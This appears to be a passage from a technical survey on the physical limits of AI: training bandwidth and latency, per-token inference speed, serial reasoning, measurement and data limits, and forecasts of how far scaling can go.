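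Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for an exchange after every update. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews methods that need less communication. The best known is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 updates before the sites combine their changes. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different groups of parameters at different times while training continues. It also shortens each number it sends to 4 bits, and altogether it needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

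The copies drift apart between exchanges, which lowers the quality of the result. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. If reducible loss falls as the 1/6 power of compute, it would be 7 percent higher with eight sites and 35 percent higher with 10,000. DiLoCo also doesn't reduce the delays between layers within each site.

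At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the training compute of Grok 4. A 72-billion-parameter run was under way on Templar, the largest active network, which had about 1/300 of the computing speed of a leading data center. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained with DiLoCo, took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Its sites alternated between 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of communication. Epoch AI concluded that bandwidth would probably not stop larger runs, but that the organizers would struggle to assemble enough chips.

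Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts, is easier to spread out. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that it requires fewer updates between chips. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts. A model writes each attempt one token at a time, but separate machines can work on different attempts, and each machine can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 in 2025.

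### How close current runs are

The bandwidth limit for H100s, 2 × 10^28 FLOP, is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest publicly known run. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run would reach that limit a little over two years after Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

Data centers could support training runs closer to this scale than the known ones. Colossus 2 could do 9 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40 percent of its 8-bit peak. Companies also use such sites for many smaller jobs. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center in December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs every month.

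The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI:

| Date | Site | Computing power, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |
| October 2027 (expected) | Google's Goodnight | 2,000,000 |
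| January 2028 (expected) | Meta's Hyperion | 3,700,000 |

The record for electric power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computation per watt. At the same efficiency as Colossus 2, Hyperion could do 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months. That would reach the limit for H100s, but Hyperion will presumably use newer chips with faster connections, and the limit for GB200 racks is already ten times higher.

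The latency wall, at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, is much further away. Colossus 2 would take about 600 years to do that much computation, so finishing in three months would take about 2,400 sites of its size. At nearly a gigawatt each, they would need five times the average output of all US power plants in 2023. With today's chips, a developer would run out of electricity long before reaching the wall. If chips became 260 times as efficient, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate of what silicon allows at 8 bits, the same run would need only about 10 gigawatts, and latency could become the tighter limit.

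## How fast a single model can reason in sequence

Many language models now work through a hard problem in writing before they answer, sometimes at great length. A model can read a prompt quickly because all the prompt's tokens are available at the start and the chips can process them in parallel. Writing is slower because each new token is an input for the next one. Every token normally takes a pass through all the layers, and the next pass can't begin until the previous one has finished. Adding chips lets a company serve more users, but beyond a certain point it doesn't speed up any single line of reasoning.

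### What each token waits for

The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, do the arithmetic and exchange results with one another. They can read and calculate at the same time, so only the slower of those two matters. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the total as

time per token = L × s × t + max(reading time, arithmetic time)

where L is the number of layers, s is the number of matrix multiplications in each layer that must follow one another, and t is the delay of the exchange after each multiplication.

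A single H100 doesn't have to exchange results with other chips, but reading from memory still limits its speed. The 8 billion parameters of Llama 3 8B take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the chip needs 4.8 milliseconds to read them for each token. The arithmetic takes only about 16 microseconds. The top speed is therefore about 210 tokens per second, and the arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. Companies avoid this waste by serving about 300 users each time the chip reads the parameters, without slowing any of them down.

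Splitting the model over n chips divides the reading time by n, but the chips must then exchange data, which takes longer as n grows. In Erdil's simple version, each exchange takes 2(√n − 1) microseconds. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four multiplications each, so each token requires 320 exchanges. On 26 H100s, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds per token and the exchanges take 2.6. Any other number of chips makes the total longer, so 234 tokens per second is the most this model can reach on H100s. The same calculation gives 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 86 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

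For large models, the shortest possible time per token grows as the 2/3 power of the exchange delay but only the 1/3 power of the reading time. Halving the delay therefore cuts the time per token by 37 percent, while doubling the memory's speed cuts it by 21 percent. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and Erdil finds that the time per token should rise roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. Google's best times for PaLM fit this well. The models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, and scaling up from the smallest by the square root gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

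The simple version underestimates how long the exchanges take. According to figures in Nvidia's communication software, an exchange among eight chips in one server takes 15 microseconds, and each doubling of the number of servers adds 10 microseconds.

### From 550 tokens per second to a million

Suppose a model has 100 layers. Some designs run the two halves of each layer side by side, which leaves two multiplications in a row instead of four. If each takes 9 microseconds with its exchange, the delay assumed in the latency wall for training, then one token takes

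100 × 2 × 9 microseconds = 1.8 milliseconds

and the model can write about 550 tokens per second. If it had to wait only for light to cross a one-meter rack at each step, the 200 crossings would take 0.67 microseconds, which allows 1.5 million tokens per second.

Today's transistors are too slow to reach that limit. Each number a matrix multiplication produces is the sum of thousands of products. Adding 16,384 numbers in pairs takes 14 rounds, and at one round per clock cycle an H100 would take 7.7 nanoseconds, more than twice as long as light takes to cross the rack. Including these additions lowers the limit to about 450,000 tokens per second. Shrinking the machine until light's travel time was negligible would raise it only to about 650,000.

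A model can also produce several tokens in one pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. If each prediction has an 80 percent chance of being right, four predictions give an average of 3.4 tokens per pass, including the one the large model adds itself. The gain depends on how predictable the text is.

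### The fastest systems of 2026

In June 2026 Xiaomi and its partner TileRT passed 1,000 tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model on an ordinary server with eight GPUs, according to Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026). Eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs would take about 8 milliseconds to read a trillion 4-bit parameters. To generate a token every millisecond, the system must therefore read only a fraction of the parameters for each token, get several tokens from each pass, or do both.

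Amazon doubled that speed in December with Trainium3SR, which keeps parameters in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports up to 2,200 tokens per second for Amazon's Ergo model, compared with just over 400 on the company's ordinary Trainium3 chips. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*).

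The Toronto start-up Taalas builds a model's parameters into the chip's circuits. Its HC1 chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens per second, according to Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained*. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports about 1,900 tokens per second for the same model on Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, which loads the parameters into SRAM.

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Time per token |
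|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, calculated maximum | Llama 3 70B | 234 | 4.3 ms |
| Trainium3 | Ergo, 1.1 trillion parameters | 400 | 2.5 ms |
| Eight-GPU server | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 1 trillion | 1,000 | 1 ms |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,900 | 0.5 ms |
| Trainium3SR | Ergo | 2,200 | 0.45 ms |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | 0.06 ms |
| Light crossing one meter 200 times | 100 layers, two steps each | 1,500,000 | 0.0007 ms |

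Reading parameters is no longer the main delay in the newest systems. According to Schilling's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, Amazon's system has 512 gigabytes of SRAM with a total bandwidth of 41 petabytes per second. It could read its entire SRAM in about 12 microseconds, less than 3 percent of the time it spends on a token. Most of the remaining time presumably goes to communication between chips and other overhead.

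The HC1 avoids both the reading and the exchanges because the whole model sits on one chip. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and needs 128 successive multiplications, each of which takes about 0.46 microseconds on the HC1. That is still over 4,000 times as long as light takes to cross the chip. The trade-off for this speed is that the chip can run only one model, apart from small adjustments, and Taalas needs about two months to produce a version for another.

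### Which problems need sequential steps

Faster sequential reasoning matters only for work that copies of a model can't share. Copies can easily share the testing of cipher keys, because no test depends on the result of another. They can also easily share repeated attempts at a problem whose answer is easy to check. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 independent copies succeeds, in about the time of a single attempt.

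Most work includes some steps that must run in sequence and others that can run in parallel. By Amdahl's law, if a share f of the work must run in sequence, adding copies of the model can't speed up the whole by more than a factor of 1/f. With 5 percent in sequence, a thousand copies finish 19.6 times as fast as one, and a million copies finish just under 20 times as fast.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems are inherently serial and that current models do too little sequential computation to solve them. Its examples include cellular automata, physical systems and sequences of decisions. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to their neighbors. In the automaton called Rule 90, each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1. This rule has a shortcut, because a cell's state after 1,048,576 steps depends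 only on the current states of the two cells 1,048,576 places to its left and right. A slightly different rule, Rule 110, can imitate any computer, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for it.

The theory behind this distinction is P-completeness. A computer can solve a P-complete problem in a reasonable number of steps, but the problem is as hard to split among processors as any other that can be solved in a reasonable number of steps. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. If many processors could solve one P-complete problem dramatically faster than a single processor can, they could do the same for all of them, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

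A language model performs a fixed number of sequential steps in a single pass. With 100 layers and four sequential multiplications per layer, that number is 400. Widening the layers doesn't increase it, but a model can perform more steps by writing out its reasoning, because each token takes another pass. Writing 10,000 tokens brings the total to 4 million steps.

The argument is convincing for exact answers to the hardest cases of a problem, but a learner can often do well with a good guess. In Go, learning replaced much of the sequential work. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero without lookahead, its network chose each move in a single pass and still played almost as well as the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Adding lookahead raised its rating by about 2,100 points, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins.

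Scientific research is harder to classify. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, contrasts a mind that runs faster with a group that gains members. A person who ran ten times as fast would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together would be only a bit faster than one. In the comments, PhilGoetz estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. He blames the way science is organized, since researchers can't absorb one another's work. Others reply that the easy discoveries are gone, and a physicist says each of his graphene experiments had to be much harder than the last. Only PhilGoetz's explanation would count against using many copies of a model, because a single faster researcher would also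 face harder discoveries.

### Waiting for an attempt to finish

Reinforcement learning usually can't score an attempt until the model has finished it. At 550 tokens per second, an attempt of a million tokens takes 30 minutes. If every update had to wait for new attempts by the latest version of the model, a three-month run could make about 4,300 updates, compared with about a million in the training of Llama 3.1 405B. At the HC1's speed, it could make about 130,000.

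Running more copies of the model produces more attempts per update, but with diminishing returns, as with batches beyond the critical batch size. An update that waits for every attempt also takes as long as the slowest one, so if one attempt in a hundred runs ten times as long as the others, the update takes ten times as long.

Developers can start new attempts before the previous ones have finished, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2. If ten groups of machines start at staggered times, updates can come ten times as often, but each update learns from attempts made by a model about ten updates old. A full attempt at a new strategy still takes 30 minutes. Scoring intermediate steps can shorten the wait if the scores reliably predict the final result. For example, developers can test finished parts of a program while the model is still writing the rest.

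### How large a mind can be

Signal delay also limits the size of any system whose parts must respond to one another quickly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a system in which a signal can make a round trip between any two parts within 10 milliseconds. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 meters per second, so such a brain could be at most 60 centimeters across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic meters. For an electronic system, Bostrom gave a volume of about 6 × 10^17 cubic meters, the size of a dwarf planet, which corresponds to signals traveling at 70 percent of the speed of light. At full light speed, the system could be 1,500 kilometers across, with about three times the volume.

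The comparison holds the delay constant in seconds, which favors the electronic system. In 10 milliseconds a neuron can fire at most about ten times, while a one-gigahertz chip goes through ten million cycles. Sandberg therefore divides the time a signal needs to cross a system by the time the system takes for one step. For a brain, the ratio is about

0.1 m ÷ (100 m/s × 0.001 s) = 1

For a one-kilometer campus of H100s connected by fiber, the time a signal takes to cross the machine is about 9,000 times the length of one computing step. To keep that ratio at 1, a machine with nanosecond steps could be at most 30 centimeters across.

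Sandberg applied this to a planet-sized computer in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015). Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross a sphere with a radius of 6,000 kilometers, so the whole system can synchronize at most 25 times a second, or half as often if each signal needs a reply. That is still fast by human standards, since he had earlier estimated that a mind thinking at human speed could span 30,000 kilometers, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before delays slowed it down.

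A large computer could run faster than this locally if its parts worked more independently. Sandberg proposes a hierarchy in which small units stay synchronized internally and exchange messages with other units on slower timescales. The human brain works somewhat like this, since low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower, higher-level ones become involved when needed. He conjectures that much larger minds could add more levels and still act as one. Nobody has built such a mind, but data centers already divide their work this way.

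Heat also favors large, slow machines. A sphere that cools only by radiating from its surface can have a radius of at most 3σT^4/P, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T is the highest temperature it can withstand and P is the heat it produces per cubic meter. At 3,600 kelvins, close to the limit for solid matter, Sandberg's example, a computer made of tiny switches called quantum dots, could have a radius of 470 meters. If reversible operation at 3 percent of full speed cut the heat per cubic meter a thousandfold, the radius could be 470 kilometers. The larger machine would have a billion times the volume and do about 30 million times as much computing. Each of its units could be about 30 times wider, but it would have about 30,000 times as many, so the machine as a whole would be less unified.

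At 360 kelvins, a more realistic temperature for a chip, these radii would be 10,000 times smaller. Pumping coolant through the machine would allow it to be larger, but the pipes would take up space and lengthen the signal paths.

A planet-sized learner's reasoning speed would depend more on how the model was arranged than on the size of the planet. If every layer were spread over the whole sphere, the 200 exchanges per token would take 8 seconds, and a million tokens of reasoning would take three months. If each rack held a complete copy, every copy could reason as fast as one on Earth. The copies could still learn together, because data parallelism needs only one exchange per update. A signal would take 80 milliseconds to cross the planet and return, so three months would allow about 100 million updates. Such a learner could test cipher keys on all its racks at once, but it could not predict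 Rule 110 much faster than its fastest rack alone.

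## Limits on measuring and collecting data

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, and a computer can find a mathematical proof without observing the world. But calculation alone cannot show which of several consistent theories describes the real world. A learner needs observations for that, and physics limits how much information each observation can provide and how soon that information can reach the learner.

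### The minimum number of observations

Suppose one of M equally likely hypotheses is true. A series of n yes-or-no observations has at most 2^n possible outcomes, so telling all M hypotheses apart takes about log2 M observations.

Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, extends this to learners that sometimes guess wrong. If I is the number of bits that the learner's guess carries about the truth, then

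P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log2 M

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain that log2 M is the uncertainty at the start, and that a reliable learner has to remove nearly all of it. A guess can't contain more information than the observations behind it, so n yes-or-no results give an I of at most n. Keeping the chance of error below δ then requires

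n ≥ (1 − δ) log2 M − 1

For example, a laboratory has blood samples from 1,000 people and knows that exactly ten of them are infected. It can mix any samples together and test whether the mixture contains an infected one. There are 2.6 × 10^23 possible groups of ten, so the laboratory needs 77.8 bits of information to identify the infected group. The table gives the fewest tests that could find the group with at most a 1 percent chance of error.

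| Task | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|
| Name all ten, with reliable tests | 77 |
| Name all ten, with tests that are wrong 10 percent of the time | 144 |
| Name a group of ten with at most one mistake, with reliable tests | 63 |

Unreliable tests raise the minimum number of tests because a result that is wrong 10 percent of the time provides at most 0.53 bits of information. The minimum stays the same even if the laboratory chooses each mixture after seeing the earlier results. Testing everyone separately would take about 1,000 tests, so well-chosen experiments can avoid more than 900.

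Language models are trained on far more data than this kind of minimum. A trillion-parameter model can store about as many bits as 1.2 trillion tokens of text contain, but training it with 10^27 FLOP would use over 100 times as many tokens.

### The heat and light that measurements need

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard imagined a box holding a single gas molecule. An experimenter slides a partition into the middle, finds out which half the molecule is in, and lets it push the partition toward the empty half. The push yields kT ln 2 of work, drawn from the heat of the surroundings. If finding the molecule and then clearing the record took less energy than that, the experimenter could repeat the cycle and turn heat into work forever, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

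Measuring a bit and then clearing the memory that stores the result must together release at least as much heat as Landauer's limit. Writing the result to blank memory can delay all of this heat until the memory is cleared, while other kinds of measurement release some of it immediately.

The minimum energy for the laboratory's 77.8 bits at room temperature is 2.2 × 10^-19 joules. A single photon of green light carries 4 × 10^-19 joules, so a camera is much more likely to run short of light than to approach the thermodynamic limit.

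Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel receives N photons on average from a steady laser, the count typically varies by about √N. *Are there physical limits on machine learning?* (Bao, 2024) shows the same scene at 512 × 512 pixels with 10,000, 100,000 and a million photons. A million photons is only 3.8 per pixel, so the random variation is about half the signal. Reducing it to 1 percent of the signal would take 10,000 photons per pixel, or 2.6 billion for the whole image.

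The variation in photon count also depends on the kind of light. Bao compares three sources that each deliver five photons on average. The variance of the count is 5 for laser light, 30 for thermal light and zero for a quantum state that always contains exactly five photons.

Software cannot recover information that the sensor never received. A program that cleans up a noisy photograph fills in details based on patterns in other photographs, and those details may be wrong.

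Changing the instrument can help more than collecting extra light. A pair of cameras measures distance by comparing where an object appears in each image. The error in the distance is

δz = z² δd/(bf)

where z is the distance, b is the separation of the cameras, f is their focal length and δd is the error in matching the two images. With cameras 10 centimeters apart, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a matching error of a tenth of a pixel, the error is 10 centimeters at 10 meters and 10 meters at 100 meters. If photon noise causes the matching error, cutting the distance error tenfold takes 100 times as much light. Placing the cameras a meter apart has the same effect.

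### Telling two quantum states apart

Even a perfect instrument cannot always tell two quantum states apart. Suppose a source sends photons that are either all polarized vertically or all polarized 20 degrees from vertical, with equal probability, and a learner has to determine which. A photon polarized at 20 degrees passes a vertical filter with probability cos² 20° = 0.883, so a single photon often gives little evidence either way.

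The Helstrom bound gives the lowest error that any measurement of N photons can achieve. In this case it is

P(error) = ½ [1 − √(1 − 0.883^N)]

With one photon, the best possible measurement is wrong 33 percent of the time. Reducing the error rate to 1 percent takes 26 photons, and reducing it to one in a million takes 100.

The quantum Chernoff bound describes how quickly the error falls as N grows. For large N, the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−Nξ), where

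ξ = −ln min tr(ρ0^s ρ1^(1−s))

Here ρ0 and ρ1 are the matrices that describe the two states, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the minimum is over all s between 0 and 1. For the two polarizations the trace is 0.883, so each extra photon multiplies the error by about 0.883. The error in choosing between two fixed possibilities therefore falls exponentially with the amount of data, while the precision of measuring a continuous quantity such as distance improves only as the square root of the amount of data.

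A simple measurement does nearly as well as the best one here. The learner puts a vertical filter in front of a detector and answers "20 degrees" if the filter blocks any photon. The learner is wrong only when all N tilted photons get through, so the error rate is ½ × 0.883^N. The learner needs 32 photons to reach an error rate of 1 percent and 106 to reach one in a million.

Bao objects that the Chernoff bound is accurate only for large amounts of data. Bao writes the formula with a factor of ½ in front, and this version gives 32 photons for an error of 1 percent, while the true minimum is 26. Bao also worked out a more exact limit for classifying two light spectra and compared it with a trained classifier. The classifier's accuracy closely followed the theoretical curve, so a better learning algorithm could hardly have improved it, although a better sensor could have. Some of these results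 were still unpublished when Bao presented them.

### Why noisy systems supply few useful features

A reservoir computer uses a physical system, such as an electrical circuit, as most of a neural network. An input drives the system, sensors read n outputs, and training adjusts only the weights that combine those outputs into an answer. Multiplying outputs together creates more features, and n outputs have 2^n possible products. A fairly small device with 50 outputs could therefore provide about 10^15 features.

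Polloreno (2023), in *Limits to Analog Reservoir Learning*, argues that noise makes nearly all of them useless. If each output is 0 or 1, the system has 2^n possible output patterns. Polloreno treats the probability p_k of each pattern k as a feature and measures how well all the features together can represent functions of the input. The resulting capacity is

capacity = Σ (average of p_k²)/(average of p_k)

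where the sum runs over the patterns and the averages are over the inputs. A noiseless feature adds 1 to the total, and a feature with 99 times as much noise as signal adds 0.01.

Each term in the sum is at most the highest probability its pattern reaches for any input. For a given input, the probabilities add up to 1, so only a few patterns can be likely at once. For the capacity to be exponentially large, exponentially many patterns would each have to become likely for some input.

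Polloreno argues that a physical system can't respond that sharply. Polloreno assumes that the running time, the energy and the memory of past inputs all grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, and that each part interacts with a fixed number of others. The capacity then also grows no faster than a polynomial. If it grew as n², 50 outputs would supply 2,500 useful features. Further processing cannot recover the rest, because a pattern with a probability of 2^-50 appears about once in 10^15 runs.

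The proof is partly informal, since it describes how the probabilities fall off without ruling out badly behaved cases, and it applies to large systems without giving a figure for any particular small one. The result does not apply to digital computers, because they store signals in the bits themselves, where they can correct errors, rather than in the probabilities of noisy patterns. It therefore limits one way of saving hardware rather than learning in general.

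A sequel, *Innovation Capacity of Dynamical Learning Systems* (Polloreno, 2026), accounts for the missing capacity by proving that the capacity driven by the input and the capacity driven by noise always add up to the number of independent outputs. In a simple circuit, heating shifts capacity from the input to the noise. A feature with equal signal and noise contributes 1/2 to the input-driven capacity, and doubling the absolute temperature lowers this to 1/3.

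The noise-driven part contains no information about the input, but it could help a machine generate random samples, as thermodynamic computers do. Polloreno uses Fano's inequality to show that the number of samples needed to learn the statistics of that noise must grow at least in proportion to the number of independent directions in which the noise varies.

### Waiting for evidence

An event can affect a learner only if light has had time to travel from the event to the learner. Physicists call the set of such events the learner's past light cone. A learner on Earth cannot have direct evidence of what the Sun has done in the last eight minutes, or of what the next nearest star has done in the last four years.

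A signal must travel to a distant instrument and back before the sender can see the result of a command. For Mars, this round trip takes between 6 and 45 minutes, depending on where the planets are. A learner on Earth that needs each result before choosing its next action could therefore try between 32 and 240 actions a day. With the Voyager 1 probe, which is about a light-day away, it could try about 180 a year. Installing a copy of the learner beside the instrument removes this delay between actions, although people on Earth still have to wait for the results.

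Most experiments are slow for more ordinary reasons. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide. Engineers test some power-plant steels under load for 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. Mercury takes 88 days to go around the Sun, and each century its orbit departs from Newton's predictions by only 43 arcseconds, about a hundredth of a degree.

Heating a material can make it age faster, but engineers then need a theory that relates aging under heat to aging in normal use, and slow experiments to check the theory. Simulations can replace experiments only where scientists know the relevant laws well enough.

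Running experiments in parallel can save time but may use much more material. Suppose a biologist wants to find which of a million possible doses of a drug is the lowest that kills a culture of cells, and each test takes a day. She needs about 20 bits of information to identify the dose, whether she runs the tests one after another or in parallel.

| Plan | Days | Cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Test every dose at once | 1 | about 1,000,000 |
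| Test 999 evenly spaced doses, then 999 within the right interval | 2 | 1,998 |
| Halve the remaining range each day | 20 | 20 |

An unlimited computer could choose the best plan for her budget, but it could not make the cells respond sooner.

The amount of text people have written also limits the data available for training. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by 50 percent by 2030. Images, video and audio could triple the data available for training. After allowing for quality and for repeated use of the same text, Epoch AI expected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens to be available by 2030.

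No physical law sets these numbers. People can write more, companies can record new data, and models can generate text. Generated text can state consequences that the training data only implied, but it adds no new evidence about the world unless something outside the model, such as a laboratory experiment, checks it.

### How much can a better learner get from little data?

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a civilization much smarter than ours that receives a message from the stars at one bit per second. The first part contains 4.2 million bits and takes seven weeks to arrive. From this and a few later parts, the civilization works out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky argues that human scientists, even Einstein, extract far less information from their data than it contains. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling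 apple by webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

Three uncompressed frames of 640 × 480 pixels contain 22 million bits, while a page of equations takes up only about 20,000. The frames could therefore easily single out one page-long theory from all the others, but only if enough of their bits depend on which theory is true.

The computational physicist titotal, who writes under that name, argues that the frames contain almost no evidence that masses attract one another. Under Newton's law all masses do, but two apples falling side by side appear to move straight down. If each weighs 100 grams and they start half a meter apart, gravity moves each one toward the other by about a nanometer in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently because the calculation omits the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder.

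More video of two nearby apples would not necessarily reveal the gravitational attraction between them. Averaging removes random errors, but it would not remove the apples' effect on the air flowing between them, which could look like attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational force between masses in the 1790s with an apparatus he built for the purpose, which had 160-kilogram balls and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

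The falling apple also fits many other theories, such as that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship or that the ground attracts everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture, which a learner that prefers simple theories would consider unlikely. titotal adds that the essay's pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain no law of gravitation.

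Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly because they have different claims in mind. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses under consideration. With unlimited compute, a learner could list every short theory before seeing any frames, so in this sense the claim is plausible but not very informative. titotal disputes the stronger claim that the learner would give general relativity a substantial probability, and has the more convincing argument. Evidence changes the odds between two theories only if they predict different things, and for an apple falling on Earth, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by at most about one part in a billion.

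Where the data do bear on the question, a better learner may need far fewer observations. A learner that rules out half the remaining hypotheses with each observation needs 30 observations to narrow a billion hypotheses to one. A learner that rules out a quarter each time needs about 72, and one that rules out 1 percent needs about 2,000. The possible gain so depends on how inefficiently human researchers use data. titotal agrees that an AI could have used the same experiments to deduce the laws of physics much faster than people did, but not that it could have done so without the experiments.

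### Choosing experiments efficiently

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data, and gave each participant up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The participant decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task, and the best expert attempt served as the baseline.

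Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, meaning the baseline typically needed 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, but final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months.

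Extra reasoning seems to replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, although the difference could be due to chance. It often wrote down predictions and decided in advance what result would make it abandon an experiment.

Models are also getting better at predicting results. Given the earlier experiments in a run, the best models had an error about halfway between that of a naive guess (repeating the previous score) and the minimum that random variation allows. A perfect predictor would need to run only the experiments whose results were uncertain.

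The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, so they could ignore improvements that might be luck. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

The tasks also gave unusually clear and fast feedback, and scoring typically took less than ten minutes. On four tasks, hiding the scoring method and the validation data cut the efficiency of two models by roughly half.

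Choosing which problems to work on may be harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77 percent. But the test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would succeed.

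If the 2.3-fold advantage carried over to a laboratory that ran one day-long experiment at a time, a year's work would take about 160 days.

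## Two forecasts that start from physical limits

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, used physical limits on computers to predict that AI had one or perhaps two more years of scaling left. Ten months earlier, Davidson and colleagues had also started from physical limits, but estimated that effective compute could still grow by 24 orders of magnitude using only energy captured on Earth. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra hardware, so a method that gets the same result from half the FLOP doubles effective compute.

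### Dettmers's case for an early stop

Dettmers made his prediction in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do everything a person can. He begins with the movement of data. A chip has to bring numbers to its arithmetic circuits before it can combine them, and smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving the numbers. His example is the cache, the fast memory on a processor. Its three levels use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have farther to go.

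He says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. Delay does grow this way in a bare wire, because the wire's resistance and capacitance both increase with length. Chip designers add amplifiers along long wires, so delay and energy grow roughly in proportion to distance.

Still, chips can do arithmetic much faster than memory can supply the data. According to Dettmers, a manufacturer could easily put 10^19 FLOP per second on one chip, but memory could not keep up. The main memory of Nvidia's B200 delivers 8 × 10^12 bytes per second, so to run at full speed with that memory, the chip would have to perform over a million operations for each 8-bit number it fetched. Multiplying two square matrices allows that much reuse only if they are about 2 million numbers wide, which is over 100 times the width of Llama 3.1 405B (16,384).

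His next claim is that GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he says, the gains have come from features that a designer can add only once, such as 16-bit arithmetic, special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Approximate prices allow a rough check, with all the arithmetic at 16 bits:

| Nvidia chip | In use from | Price | FLOP per second per dollar | Memory bandwidth per dollar |
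|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | $10,000 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 90 MB per second |
| H100 | 2022 | $30,000 | 3.3 × 10^10 | 110 MB per second |
| B200 | 2025 | $35,000 | 6.4 × 10^10 | 230 MB per second |

Arithmetic per dollar rose about fivefold, or 25 percent a year. The V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, matrix circuits and fast stacked memory, so those features cannot explain the gain. The table probably understates the technical progress, since Nvidia now keeps more of the price as profit.

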